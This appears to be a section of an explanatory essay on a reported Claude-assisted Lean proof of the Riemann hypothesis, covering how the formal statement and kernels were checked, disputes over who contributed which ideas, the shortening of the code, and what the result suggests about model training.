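A valid Lean proof can still prove the wrong theorem, as AlphaProof Nexus risked doing when the word "density" in an Erdős problem had more than one meaning. That risk was small here because the formal statement was older than the proof, so Alpöge could not have adjusted it to suit his proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. Excluding 1 is only a precaution, since mathematicians leave the function undefined there and Mathlib assigns it a nonzero value.

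The people who checked the proof used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matches Mathlib's statement, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Comparator, a tool described on Lean's package site, makes this kind of comparison. It takes one file that states the theorem with a placeholder for the proof and another that states the theorem and proves it. It then checks that the two statements match and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. The axiom check catches a proof that assumes a difficult step as an axiom.

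The checker could also have a bug. Lean relies on a kernel, a small piece of code that tests every step against the basic rules of logic. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

On 21 November, the Mathlib Initiative and the Lean Focused Research Organization, a non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed a joint statement certifying the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof passed Lean's official kernel and several others. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The checkers ran on an inert export of the proof, so nothing in the original source files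 could interfere with the test.

The joint certificate covers only the classical hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland of MIT separately checked all 175,187 modules of the code and confirmed that its five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. According to unwire.hk, these theorems include the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. There are wider families of L-functions that the proof does not cover. On 29 November, the company Axiom Math announced an extension to some of them, but its Lean code assumes three outside theorems as axioms. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that somebody still had to check that these axioms match the theorems in the literature.

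The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution and still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians (IBTimes Australia, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*). In early December, IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules were "drawn up in a pre-AI era".

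### Alpöge's account of who did what

Lean can confirm a proof regardless of who wrote it, but it cannot confirm who had the ideas. The evidence about who had them comes from Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. He published his note a day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He called the timing "horrible" and denied having a commercial motive. His description of Claude's role may well be accurate, but unlike the proof, it has not been independently checked.

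Alpöge says he modelled the argument on a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler version of the problem, a form of the Riemann hypothesis for curves. It concerns the number of solutions to equations such as y² = x³ + x + 1 when x and y are remainders after division by a prime p. That number differs from p by at most 2√p. When p is 7, the equation has four solutions, which is 3 away from 7 and within the limit of about 5.3. The square root in the limit corresponds to the 1/2 in the original hypothesis.

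Stepanov's method bounds the number of solutions by building a non-zero polynomial that has a zero of high multiplicity at each one. Multiplicity counts repeated zeros, so (x − 2)³ has a zero of multiplicity 3 at x = 2. A non-zero polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros when we count them this way. If it has multiplicity M at each of N solutions, then N × M is at most D, so N is at most D/M. A polynomial of low degree with high multiplicity therefore gives a strong bound.

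Mathematicians usually test for multiplicity by taking derivatives. Whole numbers have no derivatives, but high divisibility can play a similar role. A non-zero whole number divisible by 2^10 is at least 1,024 in size, so its size cannot be below 1,000. Root.cz describes a similar conflict at the centre of the new proof, between the high divisibility of certain mathematical objects and a limit on their size.

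The proof uses a long chain of theta lifts to get that divisibility. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different kind of symmetry. Reports of the note differ on who thought of the chain. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he found it as a substitute for Stepanov's derivatives and Claude worked out its length. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026), which quotes more of the note, credits Claude with the whole step. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) is closer to the first version, reporting that Claude suggested a length of √X, where X is the size of the sum over primes that the argument has to bound.

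A toy calculation shows why the length matters. Let R be the error in the count of primes, and suppose that a chain of m lifts gives

m × R ≤ X + m²

Each lift strengthens the bound on R, but the chain also adds a term that grows with the square of its length. Dividing by m, the number of lifts, shows that R is at most X/m + m. If X is one trillion, ten lifts give a useless bound of about 100 billion, a million lifts give two million, and a billion lifts give about a billion. The best choice, m = √X, gives 2√X, which is the kind of bound the hypothesis requires. The real inequalities are much more complicated.

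With such a formula, choosing the length would be routine. It is probably more surprising that the chain can grow with X at all without the losses becoming too large. OpenAI's model did something similar in the unit distance problem when it let the degree of the number field grow.

Alpöge, who directed the work, could not yet reliably explain its main step. He writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that he has limited mastery of some of the mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms, the symmetric functions in the later parts of the chain. He based his description of Claude's parts on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense".

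### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The length of the original code made the proof look further beyond human reach than it was. Some news reports gave its length as more than 250,000 pages, a figure Alpöge later apologised for and said had been a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). On 25 November, Luke Sernau and other Anthropic staff published two shorter versions they had produced with Claude. One has about 300,000 lines and is easier to read, while the other has about 76,000. Both prove the same main theorems, and the 76,000-line version passed independent checks by Sutherland and by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo.

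According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, the final argument took up only 6.6% of the original proof. The rest built the tools that argument needed, including many established theories that nobody had yet added to Mathlib. But 6.6% of the original is still about a million lines, so even the final argument must have been much longer than necessary.

Volunteers had tried to shorten the proof by deleting code that the main theorems never used. They could remove only about 8%, and their version failed to compile. Sernau instead expanded the definitions into one long argument, looked for simplifications across the whole argument, and then grouped it into definitions again. Some parts needed completely new arguments. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the new version takes an hour or two on an ordinary one with 12 processor cores.

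The length of a Lean proof is a poor guide to the difficulty of the argument, because it depends heavily on what the library already contains and how economically the writer uses it. The Lean version of the unit distance proof is about 16 times as long as the compact proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but that does not make it the harder proof.

People have also begun to translate the proof into ordinary mathematics. Rubinstein has published a 15-step outline of the main argument and a longer account. The longer account had reached 265 pages by 22 November but still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Root.cz reports two fuller versions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI did much of the writing, and no independent mathematician had reviewed either one in full.

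People can work with proofs longer than a thousand pages. The proof classifying the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, fills more than 10,000 journal pages, and specialists understand its parts. Two weeks of confusion also doesn't show much about the limits of human understanding. Mathematicians took about three years to check Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which he published in three papers totalling fewer than 100 pages.

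### A proof without an explanation

In the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Kevin Buzzard, who helped verify the result, said that mathematicians know the proof is correct but "just don't know what the proof is". They want a proof to explain why a statement is true, partly so they can use the explanation elsewhere. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, was excited that somebody had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI.

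A proof that nobody can follow need not contain a new concept. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to prove that if every whole number from 1 to 7,825 is coloured red or blue, some three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c². Their proof took up 200 terabytes, too much for anyone to read, because it works through an enormous number of cases by a known method. The theta-lift argument seems different, because Rubinstein could outline its structure in 15 steps.

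Before the proof, many mathematicians thought that proving the hypothesis would require new theory. In March 2026, Terence Tao said that it would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The existence of a proof does not show that this prediction was right, because existing tools may have been stronger than people thought.

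Early readings give some support to the second possibility in Tao's remark. In a preliminary review, Tao found that the proof appears to draw on the full strength of modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands programme, a network of conjectures and theorems that connect number theory with the study of symmetry. The outline also connects familiar subjects, including elliptic curves and theta functions, to the distribution of primes. If that is all the proof contains, it is a new combination of known ideas, though probably a much larger and less obvious one than any of the earlier discoveries.

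Jonathan Keating, another Oxford mathematician, is more inclined to see something unfamiliar in Alpöge and Claude's proof. On 6 October, OpenAI had announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which states that the real parts of the zeros stay below some fixed number less than 1. Keating recognised many ideas in that proof that people had tried before but not combined. At first glance, he thought Alpöge and Claude's proof used "completely different ingredients". But a method can differ from earlier work on the same problem without being new to mathematics, and Keating had not yet had time to study the proof.

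Maynard thinks it is too early to say how much of the proof is a conceptual breakthrough and how much comes from existing techniques. This seems the most defensible view. To find out, experts would have to identify an idea that can be stated apart from the proof, then search the literature for it. It would also help if they could learn the idea and use it to prove something else, much as chess grandmasters tried to apply AlphaZero's ideas to new positions. Axiom Math's extension suggests that the method may apply more widely, but the extension stays close to the original problem.

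There may also be a human proof. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shown other mathematicians a 900-page draft, written without AI, months before Alpöge's announcement. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that Masullo released it early because of the announcement, although it still had gaps. If he can fill them, people were already close to proving the hypothesis without AI. That would weaken the claim that the result was beyond unaided human ability, though Claude's method would be no less original.

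### What the proof can reveal about training

The announcement did not say which Claude version Alpöge used, and IBTimes Australia describes it only as internal. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with reinforcement learning. The reports on the proof do not say how much of that training used checkable rewards, whether the tasks included Lean proofs, or whether the project involved test-time training.

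Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. If Claude wrote the Lean code throughout those six weeks, it averaged more than 400,000 lines a day. Even at one error per million lines, the finished code would have contained about 17 errors. Claude almost certainly needed Lean to find its errors as it worked, as Gemini did in AlphaProof Nexus's basic agent. The result therefore depended partly on the verifier, however Anthropic trained the model. It also depended on the amount of computing, which is not in the reports.

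As with the unit distance proof, reinforcement learning may have made Claude reliable enough for a long argument, while pretraining probably supplied the wide knowledge of number theory that impressed the early readers. Reinforcement learning may also have taught Claude to use Lean's error messages well. Alpöge chose the method and gave directions. Readers can't tell from the published proof which of these mattered most.

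Anthropic could test this by giving the model from before reinforcement learning the same starting idea, access to Lean and budget. The model's pretraining would have to have ended before 20 November 2026, because later models may have been trained on the proof. A fair test would also repeat Alpöge's weeks of guidance, but he now knows which direction succeeds.
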